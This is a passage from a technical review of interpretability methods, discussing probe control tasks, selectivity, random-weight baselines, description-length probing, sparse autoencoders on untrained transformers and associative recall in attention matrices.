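Accuracy on the *training* examples would be informative, because a probe can fit shuffled labels there only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang contrast their control tasks with a 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, which used completely random labels to show that neural networks can fit noise. The control tasks instead assign a random label to each word type.

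Shuffling examples still reveals leaks between the training and held-out data, and repeated shuffles show how far scores stray from chance in a sample of a given size. It tests statistical significance but does not measure selectivity. The two are easy to confuse if a description of control tasks leaves out the word types, as when Barez and colleagues define a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs.

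### How recent studies assigned their labels

In *CARD*, Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026) trained probes on vision-language models, which process images and text together, to tell true from false statements about what characters in a simple grid world had seen, knew or should do. They permuted the labels at random, citing Hewitt and Liang, and reported selectivity of at least 43 points. They argued that a probe relying on spurious cues should also do well on the permuted labels, but permuting the labels breaks their connection with spurious cues as thoroughly as with beliefs. If every caption of one kind contained a telltale phrase, a probe could score 100 per cent by detecting the phrase and still fall to chance on the permuted labels.

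Some captions did contain an extra clause of this sort, and Majumdar and colleagues tested its effect separately. When they removed the clause and used the same view of the scene throughout, the best probes' accuracy changed by at most 2 points. This test supports their conclusion much better than the shuffled labels do.

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, tested whether vision-language models register that an image is blank. A linear probe separated activity for real images from activity for blank ones with at least 99 per cent accuracy at the best layer. As a control, they randomly labelled activity for 1,000 real images, half as 0 and half as 1, and ran the probe with five-fold cross-validation. It scored at chance, which they took as evidence that the probe can't separate arbitrary groups. Training accuracy could have tested this directly. By Cover's count, a linear probe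 on the 128 dimensions they used can fit almost none of the possible labellings of the 800 training examples in each fold. In a more informative control, the probe also separated real images from random noise, so its success doesn't depend on the blank image being uniformly black.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, trained probes to predict the fraction of a task's time that remained from the activity of π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. To check whether large probes could memorise, they shuffled these values across all the recorded activity, split the data by trajectory and increased the hidden layer to as many as 1,024 units. They found a large gap in error between real and shuffled values at every size. On validation data, a probe of any size can do no better with shuffled values than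 predict the midpoint, 0.5, every time, which gives an average error of about 0.25. The procedure records both training and validation error, but the paper doesn't specify which one the reported gap uses, and only a gap in training error would address memorisation.

Two studies of language models have the same limitation. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of a three-way task for 13 models of 90 million to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy ranged from 69 to 91 per cent with the real labels, but stayed between 32.6 and 34.1 per cent with shuffled labels for every model, as the formula predicts. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swapped whole sequences of labels between examples, which preserves how often each label occurs at each position. Its control probes matched the accuracy achievable from position alone, so they measured a floor for the task rather than the probes' capacity.

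In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used labels that do carry over. They had a language model reason step by step, then copied its activity at each step into a second run that had to answer immediately. A probe predicted from the copied activity whether the second run would answer correctly. Earlier work had found that the second run succeeds more often when the activity comes from early positions, so a probe might predict well just by detecting the position.

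They therefore gave each position in the reasoning a random label and used the same labels for every question. Held-out questions have the same positions, so a probe that can detect position will score above chance. In a second control, they shuffled the real labels within each position, which keeps each position's success rate but changes which questions are labeled as successes.

The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. The real probes averaged 0.79 to 0.84, depending on the model and layer, and the second control averaged 0.53 to 0.55. On one task, the real probe scored 0.524 and the probe for random position labels scored about 0.545. Compared with a control guaranteed to score 0.5, that real probe would have looked slightly successful.

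| Study | What receives a random label | Do labels carry over to held-out data? | Control result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and Liang | Each word type | Yes | 71.2 to 93.2% with full-size probes |
| Mehrafarin and Konstas | Each position in the reasoning | Yes | AUROC 0.60 to 0.63 |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Each example | No | 47.4 to 52.0% (chance 50%) |
| Hong and Quan | Each example | No | 47.8 to 48.6% (chance 50%) |
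| *Knowing Before Answering* | Each example | No | 33.2% on average (chance 33.3%) |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Each moment of a trajectory | No | Large gap, shown as a plot |
| *Refit the Probe* | Each sequence, as a whole | Only the average for each position | Same as position alone |

### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be weak. They define probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activity R reduces uncertainty about the tag T:

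I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activity, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average prediction loss, its cross-entropy, can't be lower than H(T | R). Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe available, whatever its size. They also shouldn't treat "the network encodes the property" and "the probe has learned the task" as competing explanations, since a probe can learn the task only from information in the activity.

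Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline, so they proposed control functions, which keep the labels and change the activity. Their control function replaces each vector with one that depends only on the word type. The *gain* is the information about the tag in the original activity minus the information about it in the replacement. Processing can't create information, so the true gain is never negative, though an estimate can be.

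They applied this to BERT in eleven languages. BERT's estimated information exceeded the control's in only five of them for part-of-speech tagging. It exceeded the control's in all eleven for labelling grammatical dependencies, but by at most 12 per cent. They concluded that the word alone supplies most of the information needed to tag parts of speech, which makes the task a poor test of what a network has learned about context.

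As Pimentel and colleagues point out, the argument implies that if BERT gives every word in every sentence a different vector, its activity contains exactly as much information about the tags as the original text. By Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, the same is true of an untrained transformer, so mutual information can't distinguish a trained network from a random one. Pimentel and colleagues agree that ease of extraction, which training can change, needs a formal definition. Selectivity is a rough attempt to account for it, and description-length probing is a more formal one. The objection shows that selectivity doesn't measure information, but it doesn't replace the question selectivity was meant to answer.

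Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues had rejected. They rewrote a probe's loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL,

where KL measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the true ones, given the activity. A low loss can come from activity that is rich in information or from a probe that has learned to use it well, and Zhu and Rudzicz identify these with Hewitt and Liang's two explanations.

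They then compared selectivity with gain, expressing both as differences in loss. Each criterion estimates the mutual information with an error equal to the probe's KL on the real task minus its KL on the control, apart from terms they treat as constant. If the randomisation is perfect, the two criteria should therefore favour the same probes.

"Perfect" here means that the control labels are independent of the activity. Hewitt and Liang's random tags don't meet this condition, because the word determines the tag and the activity reveals the word. Labels shuffled example by example meet it, but they can't measure capacity. The near-equivalence therefore applies to an idealised control task, not the one Hewitt and Liang proposed.

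The experiments don't show close agreement either. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with more than 10,000 combinations of settings on English, French and Spanish text, then ranked them by selectivity and by gain. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They considered this high agreement because the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion had similar correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18. But correlations this low mean that one ranking predicts very little about the other, so a researcher who switched criteria could easily end up with a different probe.

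### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by repeating the task on GPT-2, a 12-layer transformer, with all its weights reset to random values. They used a linear probe, a multilayer probe and a trained prefix. The prefix is a set of adjustable vectors placed before the text so that the frozen network itself outputs the tag.

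| Probe | Pretrained: real / random tags (%) | Selectivity | Random weights: real / random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.56 / 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 / 35.76 | 3.08 |
| Multilayer | 94.01 / 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 / 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Trained prefix | 94.28 / 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 / 7.66 | 5.48 |

Control accuracy depended on the network as well as the probe. It was lower with the random network for all three probes, by 13 points for the linear probe and 67 for the prefix. The random network probably still gave different words different activity, but Li and colleagues trained each probe for only one pass through the data, and the random activity evidently made the words harder to identify in one pass.

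Selectivity and accuracy on the random network also rank the probes in opposite ways. The prefix has the worst selectivity of the three on the pretrained network. On the random network, it barely beats the 12.58 per cent achieved by always guessing the most common tag, and Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the prefix learns little by itself. But it scores 74.48 per cent on random tags in the pretrained network, so it can memorise a great deal when attached to trained layers. Its failure on random layers may only mean that it is hard to train through them.

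Randomising weights doesn't always lower control accuracy. Hewitt and Liang also ran probes on an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's learned word vectors. The linear probe's accuracy on random tags was 75.7 per cent, compared with 71.2 on ELMo's first trained layer and 65.2 on its second. The untrained layers obscured the word vectors less than the trained layers did. Li and colleagues, by contrast, randomised the word vectors as well.

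Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily a probe can identify the word from the activity, as well as on how much the probe can memorise. This can help in comparing layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), and Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer simply had easier access to the word. Two networks can also differ in selectivity only because their control accuracies differ, even if they represent parts of speech equally well.

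### Why selectivity cannot test recall

Selectivity works for parts of speech because the real tags follow regularities that the random tags lack. Arbitrary associations have no such regularities. In the earlier example, each of the 65 tokens has a fixed answer from an arbitrary list, so the "real" task already has the form of a control task. Drawing a new list of answers only produces another task of the same kind and difficulty.

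A trained linear readout returns all 65 answers from either list, both on the random matrix and on an outer-product memory that has stored the original list. Its selectivity is therefore zero in both cases, although only the outer-product memory holds the associations. A readout too small to store a whole list might do better on the original list than on the other. But if training had also changed the token vectors, this gap wouldn't show whether the vectors or the matrix held the associations.

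Using a new list with a fixed readout adds little because the result can be predicted without an experiment. The matrix has never stored the new answers, so it should return about one in 65 of them.

The informative comparison replaces the learned weights with random ones and keeps the list and the type of readout the same. As in the earlier example, this comparison distinguishes the outer-product memory from the random matrix only if the readout is fixed.

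## Untrained networks as the baseline for a probe

A random-weight baseline is informative for an ordinary probe, even though the readout is trained, because researchers score the probe on held-out examples. The trained network's margin over the baseline can be more or less informative, depending on how they run the comparison and which weights they randomise.

### Running the comparison

Suppose a researcher has probed several layers of a trained network. To get the baseline, they draw *m* sets of random weights and run the same texts through each resulting network. They record the activity at the same layers and fit new probes of the same design. At each layer,

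margin = score on the trained network − average score on the *m* random networks.

Both probes should also be tuned with the same search over learning rates and training times, rather than given the same final settings. Activations in a random network can have a very different scale, so a learning rate that suits the trained network's probe may leave the random network's probe underfitted. The baseline would then be too low, and the trained network's margin over it too large.

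The trained network has to be compared with the random one layer by layer, because a property may be easy to read from a random network's early layers and hard to read from its late ones. Averaging over layers, or comparing only the best layer of each network, can hide this.

### Which weights to randomise

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of randomising Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also released the weights from before the first training step.

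| Random network | Embeddings | Other weights | What the margin includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Starting values | Starting values | Everything that training changed |
| Norm-matched, new embeddings | Random | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Everything except the overall size of the weights |
| Norm-matched, trained embeddings | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | What training put into the layers between the embeddings and the unembedding, apart from the size of the weights |

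The size of the weights matters because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If a layer's output is large compared with the embedding, the original word vector makes up little of the stream. Training can change this balance, so the starting checkpoint may preserve the words better or worse than a random network with weights of the trained size. Heap and colleagues found that their norm-matched networks resembled the trained ones more closely than the starting checkpoints did, especially in the larger models, and suspect weight size is the reason.

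A random matrix with the same mean and variance as a trained one can differ from it in more than what the trained matrix has learned. The trained matrix may stretch a few directions strongly and nearly erase others, while a matrix with independent random entries stretches all directions more evenly.

Whether the baseline should randomise the embeddings along with the other weights depends on the claim. If the claim is that a network learned to represent parts of speech, the baseline should randomise them. If the claim is that the upper layers compute parts of speech from context, the baseline should keep the trained embeddings.

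### Early results with recurrent networks

Training only a readout on a fixed random network predates probing. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) traces the idea to reservoir computing, where the fixed network is recurrent. Zhang and Bowman used untrained networks to check probes of LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network.

Their untrained LSTMs had weights drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units predicted each word's part of speech or its supertag, one of 1,327 labels that describe how the word can combine with its neighbours. The table compares the first recurrent layer of an untrained network with the same layer of a language model trained on 63 million sentences. "Word alone" means always choosing each word's most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

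| Probe's training data | Parts of speech: untrained / trained / word alone (%) | Supertags: untrained / trained / word alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.7 / 96.7 / 89.9 | 85.4 / 93.0 / 71.6 |
| 10 per cent | 90.5 / 96.0 / 88.6 | 77.0 / 90.1 / 68.3 |
| 1 per cent | 74.5 / 94.8 / 81.8 | 60.9 / 83.9 / 62.3 |

When the probe predicts parts of speech, the trained network's lead over the untrained one grows from 3 points to more than 20 as the probe's training data shrinks. With 1 per cent of the data, a probe on the untrained network is less accurate than a baseline that uses only the word itself.

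Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of data identifies the neighbouring words from an untrained network's activity and memorises which combinations go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a word a few positions away, and the probes on untrained networks did better than those on any trained network. The trained networks' advantage in tagging therefore can't come from better access to the neighbouring words. *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) extended the point about memorisation to two multilingual transformers.

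The same experiments show that keeping the trained embeddings in the baseline matters more when the probe has little training data. With all the data, probes on the embedding layer alone reached about 90 per cent for both random and trained embeddings. With 1 per cent of the data, they reached about 79 per cent with random embeddings and 89.7 per cent with the language model's embeddings. A probe trained on few examples benefits if similar words already have similar vectors.

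Zhang and Bowman also found that the first recurrent layer gave better part-of-speech accuracy than the second in nearly all the trained networks. The untrained networks had the same pattern (93.7 against 90.5 per cent), so the architecture may be responsible rather than training.

A trained network can score lower than an untrained one. One network, trained on a million sentences to predict the sentences before and after each one, scored 44.3 per cent in its second layer, less than half the untrained network's score. Training can make a property harder to read if the network's task doesn't depend on it.

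*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) applied the idea to whole sentences. It combined pretrained word vectors with three kinds of random encoder: random projections of the word vectors, a random LSTM and an echo state network (a recurrent network from reservoir computing). The resulting sentence vectors worked surprisingly well for classification, and the paper proposed them as baselines for trained sentence encoders. Because the word vectors were pretrained, the comparison measures what a trained encoder adds to them, and doesn't show that sentences can be classified well without any learning.

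### Description length

An experiment with 1 per cent of the data gives one point on a probe's learning curve, the graph of its performance against the number of training examples. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a measure that covers the whole curve.

Imagine a sender who has the network's activity and the correct labels, and a receiver who has only the activity. The measure is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. With K possible labels, the first small block costs log₂K bits per label, because neither side can predict anything yet. Both sides then train the same probe on that block. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block, where a label that the probe gave probability *p* costs −log₂*p* bits. A label predicted with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one predicted with probability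 0.99 costs about 0.015 bits. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process with blocks that roughly double in size. The total is

L = t₁log₂K − Σ log₂ p(label | activity, earlier blocks),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and the sum runs over all the later labels. If the activity makes the labels easy to learn, the probe predicts well after a few examples and most of the data costs very little.

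Voita and Titov call this the online code. They also used a variational code, which adds the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the number needed to describe the labels given those weights. The variational code penalises a complicated probe directly, while the online code penalises one that needs many examples.

They compared ELMo, the pretrained recurrent language model in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, with a version that kept the trained embeddings but replaced the weights above them with random orthonormal matrices, which preserve lengths and angles. The table gives results using the online code for the embeddings alone and for the first layer above them.

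| Task | Accuracy: embeddings / random layer / trained layer (%) | Description length: embeddings / random layer / trained layer (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 91.3 / 95.7 / 97.8 | 462 / 294 / 192 |
| Types of phrase | 75.9 / 77.6 / 86.4 | 1,149 / 1,081 / 570 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 80.9 / 90.3 / 94.0 | 175 / 106 / 74 |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 / 84.4 / 91.9 | 381 / 365 / 212 |
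| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 89.9 / 90.7 / 92.9 | 60 / 65 / 51 |

For parts of speech, the random layer is 2.1 points behind in accuracy, but encoding its labels takes 53 per cent more bits. Part of this contrast comes from the accuracy scale, since so close to the 100 per cent limit, a 2.1-point gap means about twice as many errors (4.3 per cent against 2.2).

The random layer achieves 68 per cent of the trained layer's improvement in accuracy over the embeddings, and 62 per cent of its reduction in bits. For semantic roles (who did what to whom), it achieves 31 per cent of the improvement in accuracy but only 9 per cent of the reduction in bits. In the last task, the random layer needs more bits than the embeddings alone, although its accuracy is slightly higher.

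The trained layer had a shorter description length than the random one in every comparison but one. The exception was the variational code on this last task, which was 56,800 bits for ELMo's second layer and 54,300 bits for the random one.

The measure also separates real labels from random ones even when accuracy is misleading. On ELMo's embedding layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 96.3 per cent on Hewitt and Liang's random tags and 93.7 per cent on the real ones. The random tags still needed 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real tags, because the probe had to memorise the random tags word by word.

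### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A probe looks for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead splits a network's activity into many features without being given any labels. Its encoder turns an activity vector x into a long list of numbers z₁, z₂, …, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b,

where each dⱼ is a learned direction and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to make the reconstruction accurate. Each unit *j* in the list is a latent, and researchers try to interpret it by reading the passages in which it is most active.

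Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. In the main experiments, each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, kept 32 latents active at a time and trained on 100 million tokens. They used the trained models and the three kinds of random network in the first table. They also included a noise control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token occurred.

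They used several standard measures of quality. Two measured reconstruction: the share of the variance in the activity that the autoencoder reproduced, and the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt vectors. Others measured how interpretable the latents were. A language model described a latent based on its most active passages, then used that description to judge further examples. In the "fuzzing" test, it judged whether the highlighted tokens activated the latent, and in the "detection" test, whether a passage contained any token that did. The researchers sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder.

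In many settings, these measures did not distinguish the trained models from the random ones. On the fuzzing test, the curves for trained and random versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The reconstruction scores of trained and random networks were also much closer to each other than to those of the noise control. The random versions of the smallest model had relatively low interpretability scores, but the gap between random and trained versions was narrower for larger models.

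Another common measure is how much worse the network predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activity. It can't be used for this comparison because a random network predicts text badly either way.

### Single-word features

One measure, the entropy of a latent's activity across tokens, did separate the networks. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the passages where it was most active, calculated the share pₜ of its activity that fell on each token *t*, and computed the entropy, −Σ pₜ log pₜ. The entropy is zero if the latent responds to a single token and grows as its activity spreads over more tokens.

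Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Latents in random versions of the largest model responded to single words such as "small", "tasks" or "trainers". Such latents are easy to describe, so they score well on interpretability. Any network that gives a word the same vector each time can support them, which explains why only the noise control failed.

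High entropy alone isn't evidence of learning, because the noise control also had consistently high entropy. Its latents responded to many unrelated tokens. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well, so a useful test has to combine entropy with how well the descriptions fit.

Heap and colleagues suggest another reason random networks give good reconstructions. Suppose a word vector is already a sum of a few features from a long list, x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros. A random matrix W turns it into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the features' directions but not which features are active, so an autoencoder has much the same structure to find. In small artificial examples, random networks with a nonlinear step even seemed to make their inputs sparser. The researchers left open which effect matters more in transformers.

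The paper's result concerns average autoencoder scores on transformers from a single family. The pattern persisted when the autoencoders had ten times as much training data. The paper doesn't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and it cites earlier work that found clear differences between the two for one-layer language models and for models of chess games.

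### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

A random transformer tests what the autoencoder can find without a trained network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the transformer trained and froze parts of the autoencoder at random values. They used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, two pretrained language models, and tried three restrictions:

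- The decoder's directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder trains.
- The encoder's directions stay random while the decoder and the activation thresholds train.
- The decoder's directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

The abstract reports that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but most of the close matches come from the third, "soft-frozen" version. With about 160 latents active, one type of fully trained autoencoder explained 85 per cent of the variance and its soft-frozen version explained 79 per cent. The version with a fully frozen decoder explained only 58 per cent, and the one with a fully frozen encoder 60 per cent.

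The soft-frozen directions are also far from random. A unit vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can still gain a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, while two unrelated random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activity typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Training can therefore still move every direction a long way towards something useful.

The results for the fully frozen versions depend on the measure. In a causal editing test, researchers swap some latent values to change one fact about a place, such as its country, without changing others. The fully trained autoencoder scored about 0.72 to 0.74, the one with a frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62, and the soft-frozen one scored up to 0.78. This test therefore distinguishes learned directions from fully random ones.

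Sparse probing finds the latent whose activity differs most between examples with and without a property, then fits a linear probe to that latent alone. With about 225 latents active, the autoencoder with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one, and the version with a frozen encoder scored 0.65, where chance is 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a property by chance. Choosing the best latent uses the labels, so the choice is part of a trained readout.

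All these autoencoders read activity from trained transformers, so their scores may still depend on what Gemma and Llama have learned. The experiment tests whether good scores require learned directions in the autoencoder. It can't show how well the same autoencoder would score on an untrained transformer, a question Heap and colleagues addressed.

A separate experiment tested reconstruction scores on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of them found only 3. The fourth type recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions, so the failure depends on the autoencoder's design. In a more realistic test, where some directions were much rarer than others, even that type recovered only 43 per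 cent.

### A memorisation probe on untrained Pythia

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026), a random-weight baseline accounts for much of what looks like memory. The study asks whether a language model's activity reveals that it has memorised a text, even if it no longer recites it. A linear probe learns to separate several memorised texts, such as the opening of a standard software licence, from paraphrases that the model hasn't memorised. The researchers then test the probe on a text and paraphrase it wasn't trained on.

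Memorised texts may differ from paraphrases in wording as well as in familiarity. Rupa and Andy therefore also trained probes to separate one set of paraphrases from another, and subtracted their accuracy from that of the probes separating memorised texts from paraphrases. They averaged the difference over the transformer layers.

Across seven texts, trained Pythia-70M had an average gap of 0.323, and a randomly initialised version had a gap 58 per cent as large, at 0.188. The random network had memorised nothing, so its gap must come from differences between the texts that the paraphrase comparison failed to remove. Perhaps the originals share standard legal or technical phrases, or the paraphrases share slightly unnatural substitutions.

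The two networks differ more clearly layer by layer than on average. In the random network, the gap was largest in the first layer (0.327) and fell to −0.042 in the last, while in the trained network it peaked at 0.643 in the fourth of six layers. Differences in wording are probably easiest to detect near the embeddings, before several random layers have mixed them. The later layers therefore provide the best evidence that training added something.

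The margin shows that training made memorised texts easier to distinguish from paraphrases, but a trained model may also have learned general differences between natural and altered wording. For GPT-2 Medium, Rupa and Andy report an average gap of 0.191, almost the same as the untrained Pythia's. The architecture and the set of texts differ, so we can't simply subtract one figure from the other. But a gap of this size is hard to interpret without a random baseline for GPT-2.

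### When the random baseline falls to chance

Probes don't always do well on random networks. In *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models*, Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2024) studied BART, a transformer with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes text. They had trained it to turn lists of database facts into sentences, and it sometimes left out a person or place. Their probe took the average of the encoder's output vectors and predicted whether the text would omit a given item.

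On manually checked omissions, the probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy gives the two classes equal weight even if one is rarer, so chance is 0.5. When Faille and colleagues randomised the encoder and retrained the probe, its balanced accuracy averaged 0.49 over five seeds. They concluded that the original result didn't depend on word identity alone, since a random encoder could also preserve word identity.

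The baseline supports this conclusion only if the probe could read word identity from the random encoder. Averaging many vectors may have made individual words hard to recover. The researchers had already checked this for the trained encoder, where a similar probe could tell whether an item was in the input with a balanced accuracy of 0.98. Running the same check on the random encoder would show whether it preserved the items' identity in a form the probe could use.

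Faille and colleagues also tested the probe on items that the model mentioned in some texts and omitted in others, so the probe couldn't identify omissions from the name alone. Balanced accuracy for omissions was still 0.74.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan's probes of an untrained GPT-2 scored far below the 93.7 per cent that Zhang and Bowman's probe reached on part-of-speech tagging with an untrained LSTM. The architectures and probes differed, but the length of probe training may also be part of the reason. Li, Cotterell and Sachan trained their probes for a single pass, while Zhang and Bowman trained theirs until the learning rate had fallen to a very low value.

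### Why one random seed is too few

A seed is the number that determines which random values a program draws. Untrained networks built from different seeds don't behave identically. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave random sequences of tokens to untrained transformers and recorded which token each network ranked most likely to come next. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, an even spread would give each token 0.002 per cent of the predictions. Given sequences of 1,024 tokens, a GPT-2-style network with 1.2 billion parameters built from one seed predicted one token 6.35 per cent of the time. A network built from another seed predicted a different token 10.20 per cent of the time, although both had the same embeddings and unembedding.

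The bias begins in the feed-forward layers. Their usual activation functions treat positive and negative numbers differently, so the average output of the hidden units isn't zero. The next random matrix turns this average into a vector that is similar for every input and whose direction depends on the seed. Attention strengthens the effect by averaging over many positions, which cancels much of what is specific to each token and leaves what the tokens share. Activation vectors for unrelated inputs therefore point in similar directions.

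These experiments concern next-token predictions, but the same effect could change a probe's baseline. A linear probe can compensate for a shift that is identical for every input. But if that shift is much larger than the differences between inputs, the probe may need more training to use those differences. The size of the effect also depends on the architecture. In a small LLaMA-style network, the favourite token never exceeded 0.09 per cent.

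In existing probe results, the variation between seeds differs with the amount of training data and the metric. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, two untrained networks differed by at most 0.2 points when the probes had all the training data, but by up to 1.1 points on supertags with 1 per cent of it. For the random BART encoders, balanced accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.02, while the F-score for omissions averaged 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.13. The F-score combines how many omissions a probe finds with how many of its predicted omissions are real. A probe that guesses can raise its F-score by predicting omissions more often, but its balanced accuracy stays at chance.

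The probe's own random seed can also affect the results. When Voita and Titov refitted probes on the same two layers of trained ELMo, the first layer scored higher in accuracy with one seed (97.48 against 97.31 per cent) and the second layer scored higher with another (97.48 against 97.38). The layers' ranking by description length was the same for all five seeds. Researchers therefore need to vary the network's seed and the probe's seed separately to find out where the variation comes from.

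Beating one random network is weak evidence that training matters. If training made no difference, the trained network's score would be another draw from the same distribution as the random ones. It would then beat a single random network half the time, and all of *m* random networks with probability 1/(m + 1), so 19 are needed to bring this down to 1 in 20. Fewer can be enough if the margin is large compared with the spread of the random networks' scores. With five random encoders, ranking alone gives a probability of 1 in 6, but the trained BART encoder's margin of 0.28 in balanced accuracy was 14 times the standard deviation between seeds.

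## Recall measured on single weight matrices

Bietti and colleagues test recall in single weight matrices using a fixed readout, so a high score means that training has stored the associations in the matrix. The network may still be unable to use them. In one experiment, a matrix recalls its associations correctly while the network predicts poorly.

### Text with trigger characters

The network trains on artificial text. Bietti and colleagues counted how often each of the 65 characters in their Shakespeare collection follows each of the others, and used these frequencies to generate sequences of 256 characters. For each sequence, the program picks a few trigger characters and assigns each a random output character that always follows it. If "t" is a trigger with output "m", every "t" in that sequence is followed by "m". In the next sequence, "t" may have another output or be an ordinary character.

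A network can store the ordinary character frequencies in its weights, but not the trigger pairs, because they change from one sequence to the next. To predict the "m" after a later "t", it has to find an earlier "tm" in the same text and copy the "m". The researchers measured in-context accuracy, the share of outputs that the network predicts correctly from each trigger's second occurrence onwards. They excluded the first occurrence because the preceding text doesn't show which output follows the trigger.

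A standard two-layer transformer reached about 95 per cent in-context accuracy when the triggers varied between sequences, and over 99 per cent when the triggers stayed the same and only the outputs varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55 per cent, still far above the 1.5 per cent expected from random guessing, so moderate in-context accuracy isn't evidence of an induction head.

### Random and trained matrices

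To find out what each matrix learns, Bietti and colleagues built a simpler network with two attention layers, one head per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. In the list below, the subscript gives the layer.

- The token embeddings, position vectors, unembedding, V₁, O₁ and V₂ keep their random starting values.
- Q₁ and Q₂ equal the identity matrix, which changes nothing, so K₁ and K₂ alone determine the attention scores.
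- K₁, K₂, O₂ and a linear feed-forward matrix F train.

The random V₁ and O₁ do little harm because they give each copied character a new vector that K₂ can learn to recognise. The random V₂ causes more difficulty because it turns a character's vector into one unrelated to that character's output vector. A trained matrix then has to map the result to the output vector, and in runs without F only O₂ can do this.

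The researchers then worked out by hand what each trained matrix should contain if the network solved the task with an induction head. In the table, eₖ is the embedding of character *k*, aₖ is its output vector in the unembedding, and pₜ is the vector for position *t*.

| Matrix | Target memory | Function |
|---|---|---|
| K₁ | Σₜ pₜ pₜ₋₁ᵀ | Makes each position attend to the one before it |
| K₂ | Σₖ eₖ (O₁V₁eₖ)ᵀ | Makes a character attend to whatever followed its earlier occurrences |
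| O₂ | Σₖ aₖ (V₂eₖ)ᵀ | Turns the attended character into a prediction of the same character |
| F | Σᵢⱼ log P(j after i) aⱼeᵢᵀ | Supplies the ordinary character frequencies |

All four are sums of outer products, like the memory in the 65-token example. The network trains only to predict the next character, so its matrices need not match these targets. O₂ pairs each character with itself regardless of the sequence, so it is a table for copying and holds no information about which output follows which trigger.

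### The recall formula

For a matrix W and a set M of target pairs, each with an input vector uᵢ and an output vector vⱼ, recall is

R(W) = (1/|M|) Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ 1[the candidate with the largest vᵀWuᵢ is vⱼ],

where the sum runs over the pairs in M and the bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. For O₂, the inputs are the 65 vectors V₂eₖ and the candidates are the 65 output vectors.

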